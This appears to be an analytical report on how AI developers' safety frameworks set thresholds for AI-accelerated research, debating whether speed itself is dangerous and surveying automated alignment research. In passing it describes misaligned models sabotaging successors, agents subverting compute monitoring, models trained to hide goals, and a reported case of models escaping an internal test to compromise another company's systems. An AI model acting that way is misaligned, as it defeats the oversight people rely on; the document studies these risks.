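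Anthropic originally required at least its ASL-3 security standard, which aims to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing a model's weights. After the split, it kept that requirement for automating an entry-level researcher but required at least ASL-4 security, which should stop states too, for dramatic acceleration. For either capability, the company expected to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels.

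Google recommended security level 3 for acceleration, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and level 4 for full automation. It emphasised that the whole industry had to adopt level 4. An internal governance body also had to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that reached either capability level. In version 3.0, Google extended this requirement to large-scale internal use. The company can still develop the model further without an approved safety case.

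Six weeks after the split, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. This narrowed the protection required at the entry-level-researcher threshold, though the threshold itself did not change.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made exceptions that depend on what competitors do. If another developer passes a threshold without equivalent protections and its actions pose a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.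 An exception based on releases doesn't suit automated research well, because a rival can automate research without releasing anything.

### The reasons compare two things

Anthropic explained its threshold in the policy's changelog on the grounds that AI that significantly advances AI development could bring rapid, unpredictable progress, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". That concern is about the speed of AI progress relative to how fast Anthropic can evaluate and address risks, but the 1,000-fold trigger includes only the speed of progress. It would stay the same if Anthropic expanded or cut its evaluation staff.

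Other numbers in the policy allow a rough estimate of when testing would fall behind. Anthropic required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and aimed to finish each one within about a month. Post-training improvements had their own six-month schedule. Excluding those improvements, the company's figures imply that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes almost seven months. At twice that rate of progress, it would take a little over three months. Assessments would start to overlap at nearly seven times the baseline rate.

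This calculation covers only the testing calendar. Evaluation could fail far earlier if a model developed a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. But the calculation shows that the company's own schedule would not break down at a doubling, and that the breaking point depends on how long an assessment takes. If AI helped staff finish an assessment in two weeks, the breaking point would be more than 13 times the baseline rate. If assessments took three months, it would be only slightly above double.

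Problems with safety readiness had already arisen without a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had lengthened its testing schedule for post-training improvements from three months to six because frequent tests left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise size for one.

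Google had a broader concern, that the theft of a model that accelerates AI research could affect "society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI systems". That ability depends on laws, institutions and technical defences, which a comparison with 2020–2024 doesn't measure. In a list of future work, Google acknowledged that security and deployment safeguards might not be enough for safety measures and social institutions to keep adapting as AI accelerated, and that other measures might be needed. It was still looking for them. The response it had tailored to the acceleration level was better protection of the weights, which keeps a thief from using the model to accelerate research but doesn't slow Google's own research.

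OpenAI's reason for having a High level is that it needs time to prepare for Critical. Before reaching Critical, it needs large investments in safety research, operations and security, and by High it should already have made significant progress on them. This is a good argument for measuring speed relative to safety readiness. But the response required at High covers only security, so OpenAI could meet it while its safety research was far behind schedule. By its own account, it would then be unprepared for Critical.

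The policies partly make up for this in what they require after a doubling. The company must then make an affirmative case or a safety case, which is a judgement of readiness. A false alarm therefore does fairly little harm. A company whose safety work has kept up, as in Case A earlier, has to demonstrate this and strengthen its security, and can carry on. A missed alarm is more serious. In Case B, capability advances at the ordinary rate while safety work falls behind, so the speed threshold never triggers a check. Other thresholds, such as those for biological weapons, might trigger one, but they cover different dangers.

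OpenAI's pairing of a speed multiple with a halt has the opposite drawback. A false alarm would be very disruptive, which is some reason to set the multiple high. But a high multiple misses more of the cases in which oversight fails at two or three times the old speed.

### Why use a fixed multiple anyway

A baseline with fixed dates keeps the definition of normal progress from changing over time. If AI progress became 40% faster every year and a company always compared it with the year before, the company would never measure a doubling. Compared with a fixed starting point, the rate would be 1.4 times the original in the first year, 1.96 times in the second and 2.7 times in the third. Measuring against Anthropic's 2018–2024 baseline would show this increase, but measuring against "historical rates", as in Google's third version, might not, because the history would soon include the acceleration.

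With a fixed multiple, the company also does not have to score its own safety work. Progress is hard to measure, but the company can at least count chips and rerun benchmarks.

Perhaps the best argument for a threshold fixed in advance is that a company can't stay below it just by being confident in its safety team. A company that wants to continue has a strong incentive to find its safeguards adequate, and under a purely relative threshold that finding alone keeps it below the line. With a fixed number, the company can still judge itself leniently in the affirmative case that follows, but by then it has crossed a published line and has to explain itself.

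These advantages last only until the company changes the text. Google's "2x" lasted less than eight months. Anthropic issued a new policy in February 2026, and Google revised its framework again that April, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting its own. A company that can replace the baseline has some of the same freedom as one that grades its own readiness, although outsiders can spot a change of wording more easily than a generous grade.

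### Does OpenAI's threshold come too late?

The forum essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, from May 2026, argues that about three years of effective progress could accumulate before OpenAI's lagging indicator takes effect. The essay takes "several months" to mean six. Six months at five times the 2024 rate is 2.5 years of progress, so three is slightly too high on these assumptions. The essay also assumes, generously to OpenAI, that research jumps straight from normal speed to fivefold. If the speed rose steadily over a year instead, that year alone would produce three years of progress before the six months began. If "several" means three months, the sudden jump would produce only 1.25 years of progress.

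By this measure Anthropic's threshold is not much earlier. At exactly twice the baseline rate, it would be met only after a full year, and so after two years' worth of progress, unless the company projects the increase and acts sooner. The difference is much greater at intermediate speeds. If research held steady at four times its old rate, Anthropic's threshold would be met within about six months. OpenAI's lagging indicator would never be met, even after two years in which AI had made eight years' worth of progress. This objection is stronger than the one based on the three-year figure, because it doesn't depend on what "several" means.

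OpenAI could reply that its leading indicator would come first, because a superhuman research agent might exist for some time before it sped anything up. The essay answers that a system better than the best human researchers comes too late to serve as a warning, and that OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for recognising one.

The complaint about undefined terms is largely right. OpenAI does not define "generational", say how many months count as "several", or explain how to decide whether two steps between models are equivalent. A company could therefore seem to produce generations very quickly because it releases smaller improvements more often, or slowly because it releases rarely. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rule that a tracked category must be measurable.

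However, the essay overstates the problem when it suggests that measurement error might hide a fivefold acceleration. The estimate of algorithmic progress it cites has an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a ratio of only about three, and some errors cancel when the same method measures both periods. Measurement error could hide a twofold change much more easily. METR's later range for Anthropic, 1.1 to 2.9 times, includes a doubling but is well below five. Lowering the multiple would therefore mean the threshold is reached earlier, but it would also be harder to tell whether it had been reached.

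Another objection in the essay is that OpenAI certifies itself. In the company's safety report on its model GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. This problem has the clearest remedy, since fixing it requires no new theory of what to measure.

### A limit on task length instead

As a replacement, the essay proposes that development halt when an independent body judges that a model's "time horizon" has passed two months. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The essay describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive itself.

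Anthropic already had a modest version of this idea, a "checkpoint" at which a model could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model had not reached it, Anthropic considered both research thresholds ruled out. Once a model reached it, the company would start testing for the thresholds and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. Anthropic used task length as a simple early warning, whereas the essay proposes making it the reason to stop.

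A task-length limit has two advantages over a speed multiple. An evaluator can test a model against it before the developer puts the model to work, without access to years of internal records, and anyone can track how close models are to the limit. The essay estimated that task length doubles about every 3.5 months and expressed hope that this would leave roughly two years to prepare.

It also has an undefined term, though, because "two months" could mean about 330 hours of full-time work or about 1,460 hours on the calendar. The essay's example suggests working time but isn't explicit, and at the essay's doubling rate the two readings are seven or eight months apart.

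The tests would also take a lot of skilled labour. If three people each attempted twenty tasks of two months each, it would take ten years of work just to establish how long the tasks take. Shorter tasks would need less labour, but evaluators would then have to extrapolate to longer ones. The link to research speed is also uncertain, because a model that can finish long programming tasks may still be poor at choosing which experiment to run.

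The replacement doesn't account for safety readiness either. In the earlier notation, it triggers when C, the capability of the best system, reaches a fixed level, whatever the value of S. It would halt a developer with excellent oversight at the same capability level as one with none. Unlike a speed multiple, it gives developers a fixed point to prepare for, but they can only prepare if they know which safeguards would allow work to continue. The essay calls defining those safeguards very valuable work but leaves it to others.

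### Precautions without a multiple

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four minimum precautions and ties them to two thresholds, neither of which is a multiple of past progress. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking.

At the first threshold, AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. A company has reached it when giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, even where AI does the work. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Both precautions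 have to work even when agents try to subvert them, unless the company has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

These precautions follow closely from the threshold. If agents do most of the work, people may stop understanding it, and an agent with the wrong goals has more opportunities for sabotage. Both dangers exist even if research is no faster than before. A company might replace half its staff with agents to save money and still advance at its old pace, and a speed multiple would not reflect the change. Comparing the losses is hard, however, because no company will lay off half its researchers as an experiment. Managers would have to estimate both losses.

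The second threshold concerns speed, but it measures how close AI agents are to a danger rather than how far they are from a baseline. Agents cross it if they could quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. A system already close to that point might cross the threshold at an ordinary pace of progress, while one very far from it might not cross at five times that pace.

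By this second point, developers should rapidly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also have enough security to stop both well-resourced attackers and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. Clymer and colleagues warn of proliferation, in which stolen or escaped systems keep improving, and of "adaptation lag", in which safety and governance measures fall behind rapidly changing capabilities. When they wrote, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release, so a government could miss a whole period of internal acceleration. Unlike better protection of the weights, early disclosure directly addresses adaptation lag.

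Matching the threshold to the reason for it makes the threshold harder to measure. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for the second threshold, because it requires a forecast of whether improvement will continue or level off. They suggest tracking the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. They describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", partly because most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare, and a developer that waited for the second threshold might have only one year.

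## Whether speed is dangerous in itself, the arguments of 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a talk at Anthropic. He proposed a threshold similar to the doubling of AI progress that Anthropic wrote into its policy thirteen months later. He saw a real possibility that AI able to do all the intellectual work of an AI laboratory's researchers would make software progress ten times faster. By software progress he meant every improvement that doesn't come from more computing power. Training algorithms had been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so ten years of progress in one would make them about 10,000 times as efficient.

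Davidson acknowledged that many economists expected bottlenecks, such as slow experiments, to hold the speed-up well below that, perhaps to two or three times. He still wanted companies to watch for three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, happening in under 18 months. A company that saw this warning sign should pause unless it had protections in place, such as security that could withstand attacks by a state and an outside body that had to approve its riskiest decisions.

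Under this proposal, speed triggers the alarm, but whether the company has to stop depends on its safety readiness. That makes sense if speed is a sign of danger. It is less clear that speed is dangerous in itself, because most of the arguments for fearing it depend on something else staying slow.

### Capabilities that outrun oversight

Davidson's central worry was that companies would have the least time for safety work when they had the most of it to do. AI research would speed up most once AI matched the best human researchers, and around the same point people might lose the ability to understand and check what the systems were doing. Alignment methods that had worked until then could fail just as models gained dangerous abilities that nobody had predicted.

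On this argument, the danger of a given speed depends on how capable the models already are. Davidson noted that running Claude 2 ten times more efficiently would have had a fairly minor effect, such as lower prices. The same gain for AI that could do a person's job would be like enlarging a workforce from 30 million to 300 million. A threshold stated only as a multiple treats both cases alike. The argument supports a speed limit that applies when models near human-level research ability better than one that applies at every level of capability.

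Flaws might also pass from one model to the next. Davidson warned that a slightly misaligned model that helps to build its successor could sabotage the work so that the successor is misaligned too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that securing and monitoring models matters much more once they can build their own successors. Suppose auditors need three months to find such a flaw. If a company builds one model a year, they will usually find it before the next model exists. At ten times that pace, the company will have built two more models by then, possibly with the same flaw. The damage depends on both the speed of research and the speed of auditing. AI could also make auditing faster, but an auditor that the flawed model helped to build may not be trustworthy.

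### Work that takes calendar time

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 taking place within ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

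MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up tenfold, including people's thinking, history would just take less time. They conclude that speeding up technology amounts to slowing down whatever doesn't speed up with it. In another version of their thought experiment, technology keeps its historical pace but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. "Technology is too fast" and "people are too slow" then describe the same problem, which makes this an argument about relative speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that rapid progress would pose distinctive challenges because human decision-making would struggle to keep up. They don't claim that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

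Their argument does give reasons to think research cannot shorten some kinds of preparation. The US drug regulator has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead, which may be part of the reason its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Better science does not shorten a notice period, though a rule change could. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advisers might not speed up the negotiations much. Officials need time to learn what they are deciding about. Learning from incidents also takes time, because people have to use a system long enough for it to fail and then work out why.

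Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the point to legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In this essay he mainly called for faster government action. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and a government power to block their release, modelled on aviation safety. He addressed the pace of AI development itself that autumn.

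### Safety work of unknown size

Legislators could avoid the delay by passing laws before the danger arrives. According to Amodei, Anthropic held back from pushing for such laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had met the same problem in its own safety policy. He wrote that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

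This uncertainty is a reason to want slack. Suppose the safeguards for a company's next model are equally likely to take three months or nine. At the normal pace, the model arrives after 12 months and the safeguards are ready either way. At double the pace, it arrives after six months. Safety work seems to be keeping up, because six months is also the average time the safeguards take, but they will be late half the time.

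A company that keeps an if-then commitment would wait when its safeguards were not ready, but only if it recognised that they were not. If it stops work on safeguards after three months, believing them complete, when the job really needed nine, it will not know that it should be waiting. An absolute limit helps because it leaves time for somebody to find the mistake, but it also delays companies whose safeguards really were finished early.

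### How a short lead becomes a large gap

Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If AI progressed ten times as fast, a lead of less than four months would amount to the same gap.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with two economies on the same "super-exponential" growth curve, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, although its lead in time never changes. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

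The result depends on the follower staying the same amount of time behind the leader. If AI speeds up the follower's research too, or the follower copies the leader's methods, the lead may shrink. But the leader can use the best AI researchers it builds before anyone else does, and may not share them. Davidson added that companies can roughly estimate one another's computing power but can't easily see one another's software progress. A cautious company might therefore speed up just because it suspects that a less careful rival is about to pull ahead.

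This argument for fearing speed depends less on unfinished technical safety work than the others do. Davidson described a company that is very good at safety, builds a superintelligence that does what the company wants, and can then overpower everybody else. He also thought no private company should decide whether the world makes this transition in one year or in ten. The company he described would judge itself ready if it counted only alignment and security and left out governance.

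Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued more directly for a slower pace in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen wanted superintelligence to arrive over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Kokotajlo favored delay because it gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. But delay helps only if people use the time, since a decade without improvements in oversight would leave society about as exposed as before.

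### Risk that comes with each step

The opposing view is that danger comes from taking a risky step, such as building a model that can design weapons, and that the date of the step matters little. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) used a mathematical version of this view to argue that speeding up technology broadly usually lowers the total risk of an existential catastrophe, even if the risk per year rises for a while. The world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also becomes richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. In the December 2025 version, they concluded that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

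In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they also separate "state risk", which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous state, from "transition risk", which comes from risky experiments. Bringing the experiments forward doesn't change the total transition risk if each one is as dangerous as before, but faster growth raises it if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous.

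Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose ten risky steps lie ahead and existing technology carries a background risk of 1% a year. At one step a year, each step carries a risk of 0.25%, and the risk per step doubles whenever the pace doubles. Adding the small probabilities gives the following totals.

| Steps per year | Years taken | Background risk | Risk from the steps | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
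| 1 | 10 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

Doubling the pace lowers the total risk, but doubling it again brings the risk back to its original level. If the risk per step stayed at 0.25% at any pace, going faster would always be safer. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether going faster makes each step more dangerous. One reason to think it does is that some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, however fast research moves.

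Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument may not apply to AI, because it concerns an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. AI that speeds up AI research moves one risky technology ahead of the others, possibly before society has become richer or spent anything extra on safety.

Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in 2002, defended speed on other grounds. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people alive today will die without radical medical advances. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. In a passage quoted in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), Bostrom writes that if the initial risk is low, developers should launch immediately unless safety progress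 is exceptionally rapid. If it is, a delay of a couple of months may be worthwhile, since each month of waiting removes more risk. Under a relative-speed threshold, by contrast, rapid safety progress is a reason to let a company continue.

Bostrom's calculation includes only people who already exist. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations would accept a longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

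A general slowdown would also delay protection. Amodei pointed out that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through regulation and that faster approval might help defend against biological attacks. A limit on AI research alone would delay less, because existing models could still help develop vaccines, but it would hold back defences that need better models.

Going faster now might reduce the top speed later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if developers find more of the available improvements in algorithms early, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research. The explosive period would then start sooner but be less abrupt. A threshold set at a multiple of the past rate of progress could prohibit this early acceleration. The argument assumes that a given amount of computing power allows only so much improvement. The earlier start would also leave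 less time to prepare.

### Deployment and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impact, because benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they distinguish inventing methods from turning them into products and from adoption by organisations, which is much slower. Electricity did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round of testing.

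If this is right, even a tenfold acceleration inside the laboratories would leave society years to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the time to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a single leak or technical failure could then undo the whole defence.

The argument works better for the economy than for AI research. A developer can put a new model to work on the next one immediately, without waiting for customers to change their habits. Dangerous events can also happen before a model is released. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and compromised another company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could call this internal use a kind of deployment, but it happens at the speed of research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes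 further and disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that misuse is another exception, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their answer to misuse depends on resilience and on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They think restricting access gains a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

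But resilience takes time too. Kapoor and Narayanan say it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they concede that the US government isn't known for doing these well. Schools, hospitals and power grids would all have to improve their defences. If this takes years and models gain new attack capabilities within months, the pace of invention matters after all, at least for misuse. Their best reply is that governments should start now, whatever the pace.

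### A ceiling set by the calendar

Both cases can be right if AI can speed up only part of the safety work. Suppose a capability step normally takes 12 months, and preparing for it takes six months of research followed by three months of work that AI can't shorten, such as outside review and supervised trial use. At the normal pace, preparation takes nine months, which leaves three to spare.

If AI makes the safety research ten times faster, the six months shrink to 0.6 and the three fixed months remain, so preparation takes 3.6 months. Safety work then keeps up until capability progress exceeds about 3.3 times its normal pace (12 ÷ 3.6). Beyond four times, a capability step takes less than the three fixed months, so preparation takes too long however fast the research becomes.

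| Speed-up of safety research | Preparation time | Fastest capability progress it can match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 1.3 times normal |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 3.3 times normal |
| 100 times | 3.06 months | 3.9 times normal |
| Unlimited | 3 months | 4 times normal |

In general, if a step normally takes T months, the safety research would take R months without AI but AI speeds it up by a factor of a, and the fixed safety work takes F months, then the limit is T ÷ (R/a + F). The limit never exceeds T ÷ F, however large a becomes. A relative test therefore implies an absolute ceiling whenever some of the safety work can't be sped up.

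Safety work can therefore fall behind even if AI speeds up capability and safety research by the same factor. In this example, that happens once the factor exceeds two. At exactly two, the capability step takes six months and preparation also takes six, made up of three months of research and the three fixed months. At three, the capability step takes four months and preparation takes five.

A company that always waited for its safeguards would stay under the ceiling without measuring its speed. A published number would still help outsiders who can't judge the safeguards. If a company in this example kept up five times the normal pace, outsiders could conclude that it was skipping some of the fixed work, whatever it said about its readiness.

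Davidson made a similar proposal in 2023. Each company would publish how fast it could safely advance with its current protections, and raise this limit as they improved. He thought no company was ready for tenfold progress. In the example, the published limit would be 3.3. Making safety research a hundred times faster would raise it only to 3.9, while halving the fixed review period would raise it to 5.7. A company that wanted to go faster would gain more from shortening the reviews, if it could do so without making them worse.

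### Premises a critic could reject

A critic could argue that the three months are not fixed, since regulators can shorten notice periods and several reviews can run at once. A thousand people using a system for a day also produce as much experience as one person using it for nearly three years. But some failures take time to develop no matter how many people are involved. For example, staff may gradually stop checking a system that is usually right.

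The example also assumes that preparation starts only when work on the capability step begins. If it could start one step earlier, there would be twice as long to prepare, and the absolute ceiling would rise from four to eight. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend early preparation for this kind of slow work, such as designing institutions. Preparing early is harder for safeguards that depend on how a particular model behaves, and Amodei's experience with fixed lists suggests that some early work would address the wrong risks.

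The tenfold figure is also open to doubt. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a very large increase in research labour helps only if the work can be done in parallel. If AI made safety research only three times faster, preparation would take five months and the limit would fall to 2.4. But the same constraint could slow capability research, so progress might never reach the limit.

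Someone who agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner could accept all the arithmetic and still object to enforcing the ceiling. If the world is already in danger from other technologies, waiting three months for a review also adds risk, and for a minor safeguard the wait could add more risk than the safeguard removes.

A critic who accepts that there is a ceiling can still dispute how high it is, because that depends on how long the fixed work takes. For a step that normally takes 12 months, six months of fixed work would put the absolute ceiling at Anthropic's doubling, and about ten weeks would put it at OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. If every step needed a new law that took two years to pass, the ceiling would be half the normal pace, and safety work would fall behind even without any speed-up from AI.

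## AI that speeds up safety research as a reason to move the line, 2023 to 2026

AI that speeds up safety research lets safety work keep up with faster capability progress, but only to a point, because some safety work takes calendar time that AI can't shorten. Some people see this as a reason to move the threshold, or to change the quantity it applies to.

The argument is that the same AI can speed up both capability research and work on alignment, security and evaluation, because both involve writing code, running experiments and analysing results. A company whose safety work keeps up with its capability work, as in Case A earlier, would still cross a threshold that counts only capability progress. If its policy then halts all AI-assisted research, it also stops work that was lowering the risk.

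### How much faster safety work has to become

Suppose safety work needs 10 months to cover 12 months of capability growth at the normal pace. If AI triples the speed of capability research and doubles the speed of safety work, that growth takes 4 months and the safety work takes 5, so safety falls behind. If AI triples both, the safety work takes 3.3 months and keeps up.

| Capability speed | Safety speed | Growth arrives in | Coverage takes | Safety work is |
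|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 12 months | 10 months | 2 months early |
| 2 times | Normal | 6 months | 10 months | 4 months late |
| 3 times | 2 times | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month late |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 4 months | 4 months | Just in time |
| 3 times | 3 times | 4 months | 3.3 months | About 3 weeks early |

A threshold set at a doubling of capability progress treats the last four rows alike, although safety work keeps up in two of them. In this example, safety work keeps up if its speed-up is at least five sixths (10 ÷ 12) of the capability speed-up.

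The one-month shortfall grows if the company doesn't wait. After a year of tripled capability speed and doubled safety speed, capability has grown by 36 normal months' worth, but safety work has covered only 28.8 of those months, leaving it more than seven months behind.

In the bottom row, where AI triples both speeds, the spare time shrinks from two months to about three weeks. A flaw that takes an extra month to find and fix would then make the safeguards late, though they would still have been ready in time at the normal pace.

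The safety work lost to a halt matters if the company's existing models already lack adequate safeguards, or if a rival keeps going. Otherwise, a company that stops all its research can finish the safety work slowly, because its capabilities have stopped growing too. Suppose a rival continues at triple speed and reaches the next step in four months. With AI's help, the halted company could have safeguards ready to share in 3.3 months. Without that help, the safeguards would take ten months and arrive six months too late. Even safeguards that were ready in time would help only if the rival adopted them.

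### From Superalignment to "AI for AI safety"

OpenAI made automated safety research the centre of a long-term plan in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large scale to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

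In March 2025 Carlsmith argued in *AI for AI safety* that people should use the labour of the most capable AI systems disproportionately on the three elements of his earlier model: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. He described two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, AI that is safe enough to use helps people make the next systems safe. He wanted the safety loop to outpace the capability loop, or to strengthen restraint enough to slow the capability loop.

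Carlsmith was particularly interested in a "sweet spot" where AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet capable enough to overpower people. This suggests setting a limit that takes effect within that range, late enough that a company's models can help substantially but early enough that the company doesn't leave the range before the safety work is finished. A follow-up essay by Carlsmith, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, focuses on using AI for safety work.

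By 2026 Anthropic was arguing that safety work had to speed up and that AI could help. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* said the company would have to improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically" in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* called automated alignment research increasingly important for safety research to keep pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the same AI systems that create risks are likely to be "among our best tools" for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI.

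But Anthropic did not offer automated safety research as a substitute for slowing down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the company's June statement that the world should have the option to slow or pause so that alignment research and society could keep up. Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic had published some of the best results so far in automated alignment research a month earlier, but he evidently did not think they were enough for safety to keep up with capabilities advancing at full speed.

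### Agents that look for flaws

The first experiments used AI to find problems in other models. In July 2025 *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented three AI agents that Anthropic had built for this. One investigates a model freely, another writes tests for a particular behaviour and the third searches broadly for anything worrying.

Anthropic tested the investigator agent on a challenge it had earlier given to teams of people, which is to uncover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. Three of the four human teams had succeeded. The agent succeeded 42% of the time when the findings of many investigations were pooled. Under standard settings its success rate was 13%, according to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. Anthropic was already using the agents to help audit Claude 4.

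By March 2026, agents were also fixing flaws. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that further trains a model, with very little human help, to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias. The agent did better on the targeted tests than methods that could not adapt as they ran.

### Agents that invent training methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu, Leike (by then at Anthropic) and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a harder problem. The researchers wanted to know how people could supervise AI more intelligent than themselves, and studied a small version of the problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. In the main task, the stronger model learned to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

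The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with the correct answers. If, hypothetically, the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student with the correct answers would be right 80% of the time, a score of 0.97 would mean the student was right 79.4% of the time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods, whereas the researchers were adjusting old ones.

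The best method transferred to both mathematics and coding, but another transferred only to mathematics. The researchers also tried one of the high-scoring methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had not found the right way to apply the method, but also observed that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

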